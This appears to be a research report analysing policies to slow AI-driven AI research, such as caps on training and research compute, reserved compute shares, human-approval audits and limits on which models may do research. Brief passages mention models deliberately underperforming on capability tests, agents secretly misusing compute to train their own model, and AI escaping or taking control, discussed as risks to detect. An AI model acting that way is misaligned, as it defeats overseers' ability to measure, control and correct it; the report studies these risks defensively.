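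The best evidence against a large slowdown comes from *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), which lists 36 innovations behind the training of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates the computing used in the original experiments. About half would have been possible under a cap equal to the training compute of GPT-2, a model from 2019, or with only eight H100 chips. A quarter needed almost no training operations. These figures leave out failed experiments and later tests at full scale, but researchers short of computing could also have used it more carefully.

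The two results can be reconciled. The experiments that introduced the Transformer took about 4 × 10^19 operations, less than a ten-millionth of what training Grok 4 took. Researchers under a strict cap could have invented the Transformer, but they would have struggled to find out how valuable it was and could not have used most of its advantage.

How much a cap would slow progress therefore depends heavily on its level. Barnett found that the compute used to develop new innovations was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and projected that by 2028 the median would be 10^24 operations among innovations that need a substantial amount. The treaty's ceiling would obstruct many of these, since some would need single runs close to or above 10^24. A ceiling of 10^26 or 10^27 would allow nearly all of them and would mainly limit how far developers could scale up the results.

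Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, tested individual innovations on two small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Two changes to how the model handles context made the smaller model markedly less efficient but the larger one only slightly less so, as one would expect if they become useful at larger scale. Three other changes, which the researchers class as independent of scale, together made training 3.5 times more efficient in the smaller model but only 1.8 times in the larger one, so these may depend on scale too. The researchers conclude that limits on hardware would slow progress but not stop it. However, two small models are too few to show what would happen at the frontier.

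Epoch AI has a similar worry about Gundlach and colleagues, who extrapolate across about five orders of magnitude. It also suspects that better data explains much of the progress usually credited to algorithms. Developers have replaced raw web pages with filtered and synthetic text, and they pay billions of dollars for data and practice environments. If these gains don't need larger training runs, a cap would hardly affect them. Epoch AI observed that models had recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute. Better data would explain that more easily than algorithms that need scale.

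Nobody has comparable measurements for reasoning training, in which a model practises on problems with checkable answers. Forethought thinks this training probably depends on scale, because a model has to solve some of the problems before training can reinforce its successes. A model the size of GPT-2 would rarely solve any. Today's models already solve some, so a cap imposed now would come too late to prevent the discovery of reasoning training.

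If a cap on training compute rises over time, better algorithms become easier to find, because strong ones stand out more clearly in larger runs and new ones become worth trying. This is a problem for *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's plan to delay superintelligence until 2040, which Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July. According to Forethought, the plan would let training runs grow from 10^26 operations now to 10^32 in 2035 while slowing algorithmic progress. Compute would grow about 4.6-fold a year, close to the present rate, so nearly all the slowdown would have to come from the limits on algorithms. Forethought doubts that developers could avoid finding better ones. For example, even a badly built Transformer would now beat an LSTM by an obvious margin.

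### The research compute outside the final run

A cap on single runs would also leave most research compute unrestricted. Like Cunningham and colleagues, felipecalerof puts final training runs at about 10% of the total. The evidence is thin, as felipecalerof acknowledges in a footnote. It consists of one estimate for one company in one year, plus financial disclosures from smaller Chinese companies. That share may also change over time. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) announced estimates of how five leading developers divide their compute among research, training and inference, which should make the figure easier to check.

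If the final training run uses about a tenth of a developer's compute, moving all of that to other research would give that research only 11% more, so the chips that a cap frees matter little. It matters more that the other nine tenths can keep growing. Suppose research compute grows 2.5-fold a year, in line with chip sales, while the ceiling on a single run doubles each year. At the start, the developer has enough research compute for nine experiments as large as its final run. Three years later it has enough for about 18, each eight times larger than before. If a shortage of full-size experiments holds researchers back, that shortage would gradually ease under the cap.

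For these reasons felipecalerof recommends a training cap only as a backstop to a limit on all research compute. A single run that occupies a large data centre for months is much harder to disguise than thousands of small experiments, which a developer might pass off as work for customers. The cap would also take effect sooner than the research limit, since it restricts the size of the next model, whereas slower research affects only later ones. Without the cap, a developer could use its whole research allowance on one run about ten times larger than usual.

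## What if the limit falls on all research compute?

A limit on research compute would cover experiments, AI agents that do research, synthetic data and training runs. Agents and experiments run on the same chips, so the limit lowers both labour (L) and experiments (K) in the simple model of the loop. A developer that wanted more agents would have to run fewer experiments.

The two main designs are both still proposals. The blogger felipecalerof would cap the research compute each company may use in a year. The AI Futures Project would require each company to reserve minimum shares of its compute for customers and for safety research.

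### What a tenfold cut would do

The most detailed estimate comes from *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, which uses the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. It compares two developers that start at the same level of capability. One holds its compute constant, while the other cuts its compute for experiments, agents and training runs to a tenth and keeps it there. The second developer progresses about six times more slowly, with an 80% confidence interval of 3.5 to 8.

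Progress slows tenfold at first, because the developer has only a tenth of the compute to train with. Some of the speed then returns as new algorithms get more out of each operation. The long-run slowdown, N, is

N = (r × 10^β)^(1 / (1 + β))

Here r is the factor by which research effort falls, and β measures how quickly discoveries get harder as software improves. In the model, r is below ten because a tenth of the compute still produces more than a tenth of the progress (in the simple model, λ is below one). But a developer with less training compute also needs better algorithms to reach the same capability, and these are harder to find, so N is closer to ten than r is. If r is 4 and β is 1, for example, N is √40, or about 6.3.

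The result hardly depends on when the cut comes. With the other settings at their median values, N stays between 5.2 and about 6 at every level of capability tested, and it is about 5 if the cut comes two years before AI fully automates coding. Most of the uncertainty comes from how fast software is improving today. Another important input, how much software progress depends on experiment compute, comes from a poll of AI researchers. The model treats training as one continuous run, but in reality the slowed developer would sometimes have to start a new model from scratch, which would slow it further.

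These projections come from people who favour the limit, and they depend on a complicated model. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in it, compared with eight in METR's own model. Changing one of the 33 could move the projected date for fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049. That parameter describes how time horizons grow, so it probably matters more for when AI-driven research accelerates than for how much a compute cut would slow it. But no developer has tested that slowdown by running its research on a tenth of its chips.

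If smaller cuts follow the same pattern, cutting research compute by a factor of k would slow progress by a factor of about k^0.78, since 10^0.78 is about 6. A twofold cut would then slow progress by a factor of about 1.7.

### A yearly cap with a tax beneath it

The design by felipecalerof has four layers:

1. **A yearly cap.** Each company may spend only a set number of operations on research in a year. The count includes failed experiments.
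2. **A rising tax.** Below the cap, the company pays a tax on research compute, and the rate increases with use. The tax starts above a threshold, so small companies pay nothing.
3. **A ceiling on single runs.** The company may not put its whole allowance into one enormous training run.
4. **A larger allowance for safety.** A company can raise its cap by winning approval for a safety case that shows it can manage faster progress.

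The choice between a cap and a tax depends on how the harm grows. felipecalerof prefers a cap if a little more capability could suddenly make a catastrophe possible, such as a model escaping control, because a cap directly limits how much research happens. Other harms grow smoothly, for example when institutions have less time to adapt to each new model. A tax suits these better because it discourages the least valuable research first and lets the most valuable continue. It also raises money that a government can spend on preparing.

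A regulator that caps research compute knows how much companies will use but not what the limit will cost them, and a severe cap could do great damage to the industry. If it taxes research compute instead, it knows the price but not how much companies will buy.

Suppose a company may use at most 60 units of research compute a year, and the tax rises steadily from nothing at 30 units to 100% of the market price at 60. At 45 units the tax is 50%, so each further unit costs 1.5 times the market price. If extra compute is worth that much to the company, it stops there. If better agents then make extra compute worth at least twice the market price, the company expands to the cap and the tax no longer restrains it.

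The tax therefore deters research least when the feedback loop is strongest. As felipecalerof acknowledges, the companies most willing to pay may also create the most risk. Tradable research permits, like those for carbon emissions, would have the same problem because they would go to whoever could pay most. felipecalerof rejects them because a tonne of carbon does the same harm wherever it comes from, but a computing operation in a frontier developer's research is not equivalent to one in a startup's.

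The ceiling on single runs matters most in the first year or two. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* notes that a developer whose total compute grows more slowly could still increase training compute fivefold a year for another one or two years by taking chips from other uses. A yearly cap without a ceiling would allow this.

The larger allowance gives companies a commercial reason to invest in safety, but it also reverses some of the slowdown. By the k^0.78 rule, a company whose allowance grew by half would progress about 1.4 times as fast. That may be worthwhile if the safety case is sound, but as with audits, reviewers would have no settled way to show that a model is safe.

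A company could also get around a per-company cap by splitting itself into several, so the regulator would have to count related companies together. Another weakness is that a uniform cap restricts only the leaders, which lets followers catch up. Since companies also learn from one another's published research, felipecalerof thinks an industry-wide cap might be necessary as well.

### Reserving compute for customers and published safety research

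In August 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed that frontier developers use at least 70% of their compute for external inference (running models for customers) and at least 25% for safety research whose results they publish. About 5% would remain for research that makes models more capable. The percentages are examples, and the government would adjust them as it measured what the models could do. Raising the share for external inference to 100% would halt frontier development, so a government could use one rule for several alert tiers and change only the percentages.

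The project recommends trying out a safety minimum of 5% to 20% now. It would apply much stronger limits around the point it calls Automated Coder, when companies would rather lay off all their human software engineers than stop using AI. Its team members' median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030, and the members disagree about whether strong limits would already be worthwhile.

The publication requirement means that nobody has to decide whether an experiment is safety research or capability research. Regulators would struggle to make that distinction, because developers know more about their own work and much of it serves both purposes. An experiment on why a model misleads its users, for example, could also show how to train a more useful one. Under the proposal, developers publish the results and nearly all the code. A developer that used its safety compute to find a better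 training method would therefore pay the full cost of a method its competitors could use for free. An auditor mainly has to check that the developer published the work.

However, if developers had to publish everything, they would avoid using their production code in safety experiments, and the results might not apply to their real models. The AI Futures Project would therefore let them withhold some code with advance approval, for example if it revealed the design of a model. Researchers could ask auditors for further exceptions, but auditors would make sure that any advances in capabilities were still published.

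The project suggests starting with a safety minimum of about 5% and raising it towards 25% once the arrangement works. At 5%, it would not matter much if the whole amount went to capabilities. Starting low is sensible because publishing a capability discovery removes the finder's advantage but speeds up everybody else.

The customers' share of computing needs its own protection because a developer could use it to get training data. The developer could sell computing to an outside company that generates the data and sells it back. The auditor would see a paying customer, but the developer would get much the same benefit as from running the job itself. A developer could also train on the records of its ordinary customers. To prevent both, the design bans developers from buying AI-generated data and from training on customer data or anything else they keep from external inference.

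The ban on buying data may be too narrow. A developer short of research compute could rent a competitor's agents to write code or plan experiments, and the competitor would count this as serving a customer. Combining the ban with felipecalerof's rule would close this gap, because that rule counts any paid outside AI service that benefits a company's research towards that company's own cap.

### One developer before and after

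In a successor proposal published by the AI Futures Project in November, Dean and Larsen illustrate how one developer's compute might be divided before and after a limit. Their version caps capability research directly and sets no separate minimums for customers and safety. The last column shows the August shares for comparison.

| Use of compute | Before | After, Dean and Larsen's example | After, August shares |
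|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% | 70% |
| Serving customers and training on the results | 2% | 1% | Banned |
| Screening for misuse | 4% | 11% | Not separate |
| Capability research | 64% | 19% | 5% |
| Safety and other research | 4% | 11% | 25% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% | Not separate |

Suppose the developer has 100,000 chips. Before the rule, it uses 66,000 of them to improve its models, including the 2,000 that serve customers and also supply training data. Under the August shares, it may use only 5,000 for this. Safety research grows from about 4,000 chips to 25,000, and the number serving customers more than triples.

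Some of the safety research would still advance capabilities, even though the developer has to publish it. In its projections, the AI Futures Project assumes that this spillover is worth another 5% of the developer's compute, so the effective share for capability research is 10%. It also assumes that the rule begins at Automated Coder, and it uses the median settings of two of its forecasters. The k^0.78 rule gives a rough idea of the slowdown at different shares, compared with the 66% in the example:

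| Effective share for capability research | Cut in compute | Slowdown | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (Dean and Larsen's example) | 3.3-fold | 2.5 times | 1.9 to 2.9 |
| 15% | 4.4-fold | 3.2 times | 2.2 to 3.8 |
| 10% (August shares, with spillover) | 6.6-fold | 4.3 times | 2.8 to 5.5 |
| 5% (August shares, no spillover) | 13-fold | 7.5 times | 4.1 to 10 |

The slowdown depends heavily on how much of the safety compute also helps capabilities. If half of it did, instead of a fifth, the slowdown would drop from 4.3 times to 2.8. The safety share is five times as large as the capability share, so a small change in how developers use it can matter more than the whole 5% that the rule officially allows for capabilities.

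Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. Based on the figures in the table, such a cap would add a year to research that would otherwise take about five and a half months. They think a year is probably too little to prevent AI from taking control, and want governments to use that year to prepare something that lasts longer.

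In the AI Futures Project's August example, progress is slower, and getting from Automated Coder to AI that outperforms the best human experts at nearly everything would take 18 months at full speed. A 4.3-fold slowdown would stretch this to about six and a half years. The project does not expect American developers to follow the rule for that long without an international agreement, because it estimates that Chinese developers would catch up in about a year if the Americans stopped completely.

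### A share or a fixed amount?

The slowdowns in the table compare a developer under the rule with the same developer without it. Compared with today's speed, the slowdown would shrink as the developer bought more chips, because its fixed share would amount to more compute. If its total compute grew 2.5-fold a year, in line with chip sales, a developer with an effective share of 10% would be back to its pre-rule amount of compute for capability research after about two years. With an effective share of 20%, that would take 16 months.

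A limit set as a share also rewards a developer for growing the rest of its business. Under the August rule, for every 14 chips it adds to serve customers, it can add one for capability research. The regulator could tighten the shares as the developer grows, but felipecalerof's cap on the amount of compute is simpler because it rises only as fast as the regulator allows.

The advantage of limiting the share of compute used for research, rather than the amount, is that it slows followers as well as leaders. But it can be very harsh on followers. If idle chips don't count towards the total, a developer that can sell only 35% of its compute to customers has to switch half its chips off to meet the 70% minimum. A new company with no product could do no research at all. A government could combine the two rules by limiting the share for companies above a certain size and capping the amount for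 the largest.

### What counts as research?

Without a publication rule, someone has to sort a developer's jobs into categories. Some jobs are easy to classify, such as training a larger model. It is less clear how to classify generating synthetic data that the company uses partly for a safety test and partly for training, or having its model do the accounts. felipecalerof would count a job if the company controls the compute and the output benefits its research in some way. Under that test, the synthetic data would count toward the cap and the accounts would not.

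Dean and Larsen also draw the line broadly. They count a job as capability research if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it helps safety too. This includes generating or filtering data, and any internal use of models that supports such work. They admit that the definition has many edge cases, but argue that the exact boundary matters little as long as developers cannot greatly improve their models with the exempt compute. Auditors or the company would pick perhaps 30 exempt projects at random, weighted by the compute each used, and the company would describe those instead of publishing all exempt research.

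A broad definition makes evasion harder, but it also puts useful safety research under the cap. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the people behind the AI Futures Project's long-term plan, treats this as a serious loss. For a ten-year international slowdown, the author gives a 95% chance of a great future if governments manage it well, but only 50% if they simply impose harsh compute caps with no exemption for safety research. With no slowdown, the figure is 20%. These are personal guesses, but they imply that even a crude cap is much better than no slowdown.

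The publication rule avoids the definition problem but weakens the incentive to do good safety research, because competitors can use the results. A developer that has to spend a quarter of its compute on safety could satisfy the rule with compute-heavy experiments that produce little useful knowledge. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* suggests large subsidies for alignment research, or temporary patents on safety techniques that would let their inventors deploy more capable models. Whoever grants the subsidies or patents would still have to judge whether the research was any good, which the publication rule was partly meant to avoid.

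Whichever definition a government chose, auditors would need reliable records of what each chip was doing. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly all limits on research inputs depend on such records, even limits that aren't defined in terms of compute.

### Stockpiled data and better algorithms

A developer that knows a limit is coming can prepare for it. The AI Futures Project warns that companies might generate training data in advance and use it when compute is scarce. In the example above, three months of research before the rule uses as much compute as 40 months at the 5% share. Using a tenth of that compute to stockpile data would give the developer the equivalent of four extra months' allowance under the limit.

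Short notice would reduce the problem, but it conflicts with the project's advice to run trials first, because a trial tells developers what to expect. It might be better to count stored data against the allowance when a developer uses it in training. Auditors would then need to know when the developer generated each dataset and how much compute it took. Code and algorithms written in advance would be harder to deal with, because using them takes up no compute and regulators can't erase researchers' knowledge of them.

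Human researchers could also keep working under the limit and finding ways to run models more cheaply. The AI Futures Project concedes that this would continue even if developers had to devote all their compute to customers. In the simple model, the limit reduces the chips available for agents (M), while better software (A) lets each remaining chip run more of them. *The Price of Progress* found that better software made models three times cheaper to run each year. At that rate, a developer could restore its original number of agents about 21 months after a 6.6-fold cut in chips.

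Experiments would not recover in the same way, because the developer would still have far fewer chips to run them on. If research depends mainly on experiments, as the AI Futures Project's model assumes, agents that need less compute would restore little of the lost speed. How easily labour can replace experiments therefore matters less when the limit begins than it does later, as software improves.

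### Most of the delay comes too early

The AI Futures Project's main criticism of its own proposal is that, under a constant share, most of the delay comes while AI is still relatively weak. Suppose three successive stages of progress would take 12, six and three months without a limit. Making research 4.3 times slower adds about 40 months to the first stage, 20 to the second and only ten to the third. Yet the third stage is the most dangerous, and the one in which AI systems could help most with safety research.

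To add 40 months to the third stage as well, the limit would have to make research about 14 times slower, which would leave about 2% of the developer's compute for capability research, including spillover. The government could start with a larger share and reduce it as capabilities rise. It would need to measure capabilities accurately, because at that stage adjusting the share a few weeks late could use up much of the time gained. Developers might also train their models to do badly on the tests, although the project thinks auditors could probably detect this.

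Extra time at an early stage still has some value. If a developer's security is poor, it may be better to keep weaker models for longer than to build stronger ones that thieves could steal. And a government that waits for the most dangerous stage before acting may recognise it too late.

Another remedy is to combine the cap with a rule that developers may do research only with older models. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, consider the cap about as good as such a rule, or slightly better. They would prefer both, because the cap would bring an immediate slowdown and the rule a longer-term one.

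### What would the public lose?

Slower research would delay whatever good the next models could do. The Institute for Progress (IFP) gives faster economic growth and new cures for disease as examples, and says that slowing AI is a serious decision. But its own version of pacing would move chips and staff to serving customers and to applied systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins. IFP argues that this might spread the benefits of AI further than if developers concentrated on their own research.

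In the example, customers get over three times as many chips. They would have cheaper or more plentiful access to existing models but wait longer for better ones. A hospital that can already use today's models would probably gain, while a laboratory whose problem is too hard for them would lose. The gain also depends on demand, since chips reserved for customers help nobody if they sit idle.

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) uses an economic model to compare taking compute for safety research from customers with taking it from capability research. Taking it from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each advance, but customers wait longer for the benefits. If those benefits are large enough, taking the compute from customers sacrifices less. In the baseline simulation, taking compute from customers and concentrating the safety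 research early cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is lower. The best rule Gan tested that also reduced capability research did at most one percentage point better.

Gan's result is a reasonable challenge to the idea that safety research needs a slowdown, but it assumes a regulator who must meet a deadline for every new capability and keep customers' losses within a limit. It therefore doesn't rule out a larger benefit from a slowdown longer than those deadlines allow. Gan also finds that committing to fixed shares early has little downside unless safety research advances capabilities. That same spillover could undo much of the AI Futures Project's slowdown.

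Gan's result also shows that a safety minimum slows the loop only if another rule, such as a cap on research or a minimum for customers, forces the extra chips to come out of capability research. Without such a rule, the developer in the example could raise safety research from 4% to 10% of its compute by taking all the extra chips from customers or using idle ones, and its agents and experiments would continue at full speed.

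## Can the part played by AI agents in research be limited?

A government could also leave a developer's chips alone and restrict what its AI agents do in research. Human researchers could carry on as before, but better models would add less to research labour (L). Four kinds of rule would do this:

| Rule | What a regulator would measure | How it would slow research |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum share: agents may do only a set part of the research | How far AI automates each task, and how much each task counts | People have to do the rest at their own speed |
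| Human approval: people must approve certain steps | Who approved each step, and whether they understood it | Agents' work waits for people |
| Capability ceiling: only models below a set level may do research | Test scores of every model used for research | Agents stop getting more capable |
| Minimum age: only models above a set age may do research | When each model finished training, and which jobs it does | Each improvement reaches research late |

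International scientists called for human approval in 2024. The AI Futures Project proposed a minimum age in August 2026 and suggested a capability ceiling as a more complicated alternative. A fourth option, a maximum share, is the hardest to define, though it may look the simplest.

### A share of what?

Suppose research is a fixed list of tasks that must follow one another. Agents take over tasks that used to fill a fraction s of the time, and do them almost instantly. People still need the rest of the time, so by Amdahl's law the whole job speeds up by at most

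speed-up = 1 / (1 − s)

Research goes twice as fast when AI agents do 50% of the work, ten times as fast at 90% and twenty times as fast at 95%. A regulator who mistook 95% for 90% would therefore let research go twice as fast as intended.

A cap on s, the share of research work done by agents, would be powerful if a regulator could measure it. With a cap of 50%, agents could at most double the speed of a given staff, however capable they became, and the loop would stop accelerating unless the developer hired more people. But s is defined by how people did research before they had agents, and they no longer work that way. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog calls the "fraction of work done by AIs" a relatively useless measure, because having AI changes what work a company does.

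If a regulator measured AI's share of research by the hours people would need to do the same work, the measure could include work that people would not otherwise have done. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in the company's API, the interface through which other software uses its models, by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that this would have taken a person four years, so without AI probably nobody would have done it. Counting those four years would raise the agents' share even though they took over nothing that people had been doing. Developers also use models on a massive scale to filter training data and grade answers, as Toner and colleagues describe. If the regulator counted the hours people would need for all this, AI's share might already be close to 100%.

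Counting tasks instead of hours avoids this problem but creates others. Anthropic calculated its automation figures this way, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026). The company drew about 15,000 research tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 detailed categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the automation from 0 (no AI) to 5 (fully autonomous). The scale comes from Epoch AI, which has its own list of more than sixty research tasks.

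On this scale, the 26% of Anthropic's research that AI did with only high-level supervision in August is work that Claude "leads". Claude at least "collaborates" on more than 90%. A cap of 50% would therefore have no effect yet if it covered only work that Claude leads, but would force Anthropic to reorganise most of its research if it also covered collaboration. Developers could also lower the agents' share by adding tasks for people. If agents led 26 tasks out of 100, adding 30 small tasks for people would reduce the agents' share to 20% without reducing the work they do.

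Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, accept that no single measure is enough and propose 14, including how researchers spend their time, how much of the research budget goes to capital rather than staff, and how often AI takes part in high-stakes decisions. Together these would show a regulator fairly well whether automation was increasing. But a legal cap has to be set on one number, and each of these measures can change for reasons unrelated to the speed of research.

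### What eight times as much code implies

Lines of code are easy to count but a poor guide to speed. The Decoder reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, and that the company's leaders estimate the share at above 90% if scripts and experimental code are included. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

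Suppose an engineer used to merge 100 lines of code a day and now merges 800, of which Claude writes about 640 and the engineer about 160. If a regulator capped Claude's share at 50%, the two could still write 160 lines each. That total of 320 lines is over three times what the engineer merged before using agents.

Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated what the eightfold rise implies for the speed of research. The simplest version of the calculation is

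U = M^β

U is how many times more productive researchers become, M is the factor by which code output rises, and β is the share of their time researchers spent coding before they had AI. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, U is √8, or about 2.8. This assumes that AI helps only with code.

The answer is higher than 1/(1 − s) allows, since coding was half of the work and doing it instantly should only double the speed. Kwa's formula differs because it assumes that researchers can change how they work. For example, when code takes little effort to write, they can run more experiments instead of thinking longer about which one to run. Kwa shows that if they couldn't substitute at all, it would make sense to write at most twice as much code, because any more would go unused until other work caught up. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that they can substitute to some extent, and that 1/(1 − s) is not a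 strict ceiling.

How easily coding can substitute for other work has surprisingly little effect on U. When Kwa varied the elasticity of substitution between them from 0.5 to 2, U stayed between 2.75 and 2.91. If AI speeds up routine code much more than important code, U falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. Kwa's central estimate of U is about 2.5.

All of this depends on the extra code being useful. In an experiment METR ran in early 2025, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines for each job when they could use AI, though the estimate comes from only ten people. Correcting for the extra lines reduces the eightfold rise to 4.4-fold and U to about 2. Some of the code, such as a tool that draws a diagram of a project's tasks, would also never have been worth writing by hand. People can also misjudge whether AI helps them. Developers in the METR experiment thought it had made them about 20%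 faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

Even so, a twofold or threefold speed-up is more plausible than the fivefold one that comes from putting the 80% share of code into 1/(1 − s). Overall progress speeds up less than that, because research also needs computing power. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research in which labour has an exponent of 0.55, so a 2.8-fold gain in labour speeds up progress about 1.8 times.

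Under this formula, researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive to double the speed of progress. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt guesses about five times, and thinks the AI Futures Project's model implies about eight. These multiples correspond to agents doing 71%, 80% and 88% of the original work (s). A regulator who wanted to keep AI from doubling the pace would have to choose a cap in that range, and would have no reliable way to tell how much of the work a developer's agents were doing.

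### When does human approval slow research?

In a 2024 statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings, scientists said that no AI system should copy or improve itself without "explicit human approval and assistance". Requiring approval avoids the need to calculate AI agents' share of the research, but the rule has to specify what people must approve.

People could not approve every decision that AI agents make. Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026, IT之家 reports. If a person spent ten seconds on each, the company would need about 17,000 full-time reviewers. Instead, an automated system checks actions before agents carry them out, and it blocked about one in 47,000. Another system flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for closer review after the agents have acted, and people see about 50 of them.

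A workable rule would therefore list a few important steps, such as starting a large training run, changing the training method, adding a new dataset or giving a new model research work. The delay then depends on how much effort approval takes. Suppose agents do a fraction s of the original work almost instantly, and a person then needs a fraction r of the time it used to take in order to understand and approve the result. The speed-up is at most

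speed-up = 1 / (1 − s + s × r)

If agents do 90% of the work and people approve it without looking, research can still go up to ten times faster. If checking the agents' work takes a twentieth of the time people would have needed to do it themselves, research can go up to 6.9 times faster, and if it takes a fifth, up to 3.6 times. So an approval rule slows research only to the extent that people examine what they approve.

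People are examining less and less of the work AI does in research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes an OpenAI researcher who says "I myself barely look at raw code anymore", and cites randomised experiments in which people who learned a programming library with AI help were worse at understanding, reading and debugging code afterwards. Anthropic now has an automated reviewer read every proposed change to its code, and expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't keep up with Claude. That gives any developer a strong reason to remove people from the process, whereas a rule requiring human approval would deliberately keep the bottleneck in place.

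To stop approval from becoming a formality, Bodkin and colleagues propose something like an oral exam. Independent auditors pick a piece of research, such as a completed experiment or a new dataset, and spend about 90 minutes questioning the people responsible. The researchers may use AI to find and display their work but not to answer questions. Between them, they have to explain the design, how the code behaves and why they made the main decisions, but not why the trained model behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry can fully explain that.

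If a team fails an audit, the developer may not release anything that depends on the work, even internally, until the team has fixed the problem. A team that fails repeatedly is suspended from releasing anything. Auditors need to check only a sample of projects. If a quarter of a developer's projects would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of catching at least one, but if only 5% would fail, the same chance takes 90 audits.

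Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a three-month trial with 22 audits would take only about 150 hours of the developer's staff time. The slowdown would come instead from researchers having to understand their agents' work all year round in case they were audited. It would shrink if agents became better at explaining their work, but that would be a good outcome, since people would be faster and still in control. Nobody has tried the audits yet, and the proposed trial would not restrict a developer that failed.

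### The "bare minimum" safeguards

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) also addresses what counts as real approval. After a two-day workshop with 20 experts from several countries, Clymer, Duan and colleagues recommended four safeguards and said when developers should have them in place.

Two of these are due by the time agents "automate most internal research and engineering". Clymer and colleagues define this as the point where a developer would lose more productivity by giving up its agents than by laying off half its software engineers and researchers. Kwa's central estimate is that agents made Anthropic's researchers 2.5 times as productive by mid-2026. If so, giving up the agents would have reduced the researchers' output by 60%, and Anthropic had already passed this point. On Greenblatt's lower estimate of 1.6 times, the loss would have been 38%, and Anthropic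 probably had not yet reached it.

The other two are due by the time agents could reach catastrophic capabilities quickly (for example, within a year), with little human help and less than 100 times the compute used to train a frontier model. Catastrophic capabilities are those that could disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people.

| Safeguard | Would it slow research? |
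|---|---|
| Developers thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their models | Yes, if people have to keep up with agents |
| Developers can detect agents misusing large amounts of compute | Slightly, through monitoring and any limits on experiments |
| Developers quickly tell their governments about potentially catastrophic new risks | Not unless the government acts |
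| Developers can stop people and AI systems from stealing their critical software | Slightly, by taking up staff time |

Requiring people to understand how a model was trained and tested is the only one of the four that could slow the loop much. Clymer and colleagues write that developers should not rely on AI to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust it, so people would have to do much of this work. But the requirement covers only safety-critical details, so agents could still speed up the rest of the research. A developer could also meet the requirement by assigning more people to understand those details.

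The other three would mostly make fast research safer. Detecting misuse of compute, for instance, would stop an agent from secretly training its own model but would not affect the experiments its developer wanted. Better security would stop anyone from stealing a model and letting it improve itself. But Clymer and colleagues also suggest that governments may need new legal powers to intervene quickly after a warning, and those could slow research a great deal.

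They describe the two thresholds as communication tools, not triggers for action, so an alert tier would need a more exact entry condition. They also think most of the practices would take more than two years to prepare, so a government should require them before the threshold is reached.

### A ceiling on the models that may do research

A capability ceiling stops agents from getting better at research but doesn't limit how much of it they do. The AI Futures Project suggests setting the ceiling on a scale such as the Epoch Capabilities Index. At the extreme, a government could ban AI from research altogether. The project thinks a permanently fixed ceiling would be feasible for one country acting alone only if the ceiling was fairly high.

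A fixed ceiling would stop the loop from making research agents more capable, but developers could still run more of them. *The Price of Progress* found that running costs fall threefold a year. At that rate, a developer could after a year run three times as many agents of the permitted capability on the same chips. In the square-root case, research would then go about 1.7 times as fast.

Measurement is a greater difficulty. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a guide to the index, notes that most benchmarks are too easy for Claude Mythos Preview, which makes its score less certain, and that scores change with the choice of benchmarks. These problems are worst for the newest models, which a ceiling would exclude most often. A general index can also miss a model that is outstanding at AI research but ordinary at everything else. The AI Futures Project would therefore give more weight to dangerous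 skills such as AI research. Testers could catch a model that deliberately does badly by training it briefly on research tasks and checking whether its score jumps.

In June, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the nonprofit research group Fast.ai, proposed a simpler ceiling, under which the company with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for frontier AI work, while everyone else could (Fortune, 2026). Howard argued that "by definition, this means the frontier doesn't advance". But a competitor could advance the frontier by using the top model to build a better one. The rule would mainly shrink the leader's lead. To slow the whole industry, the ceiling would have to apply to every frontier developer.

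### A nine-month wait

A minimum age for models used in AI research would not require testing their capabilities. The AI Futures Project's best guess is that only models that finished training at least nine months ago should conduct or assist AI research. A regulator would need to know when each model finished training and which models a developer's research jobs use, and both are matters of record.

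If time horizons double every 3.6 months, nine months is 2.5 doublings, which is a factor of nearly six. When the newest models could handle tasks that take a skilled person 24 hours, research agents would be limited to tasks of about four hours. The gap depends on how fast AI is improving:

| Time horizons double every | Doublings in nine months | Newest models ahead of research models by |
|---|---|---|
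| 7 months (the earlier trend) | 1.3 | 2.4 times |
| 3.6 months | 2.5 | 5.7 times |
| 1.8 months | 5 | 32 times |

The same rule therefore burdens a developer much more when progress is fast. If progress slows, the gap narrows and the rule becomes milder without a regulator adjusting it. The AI Futures Project hopes this will make the rule acceptable to people who doubt that AI-driven research will take off, since they would expect it to have little effect.

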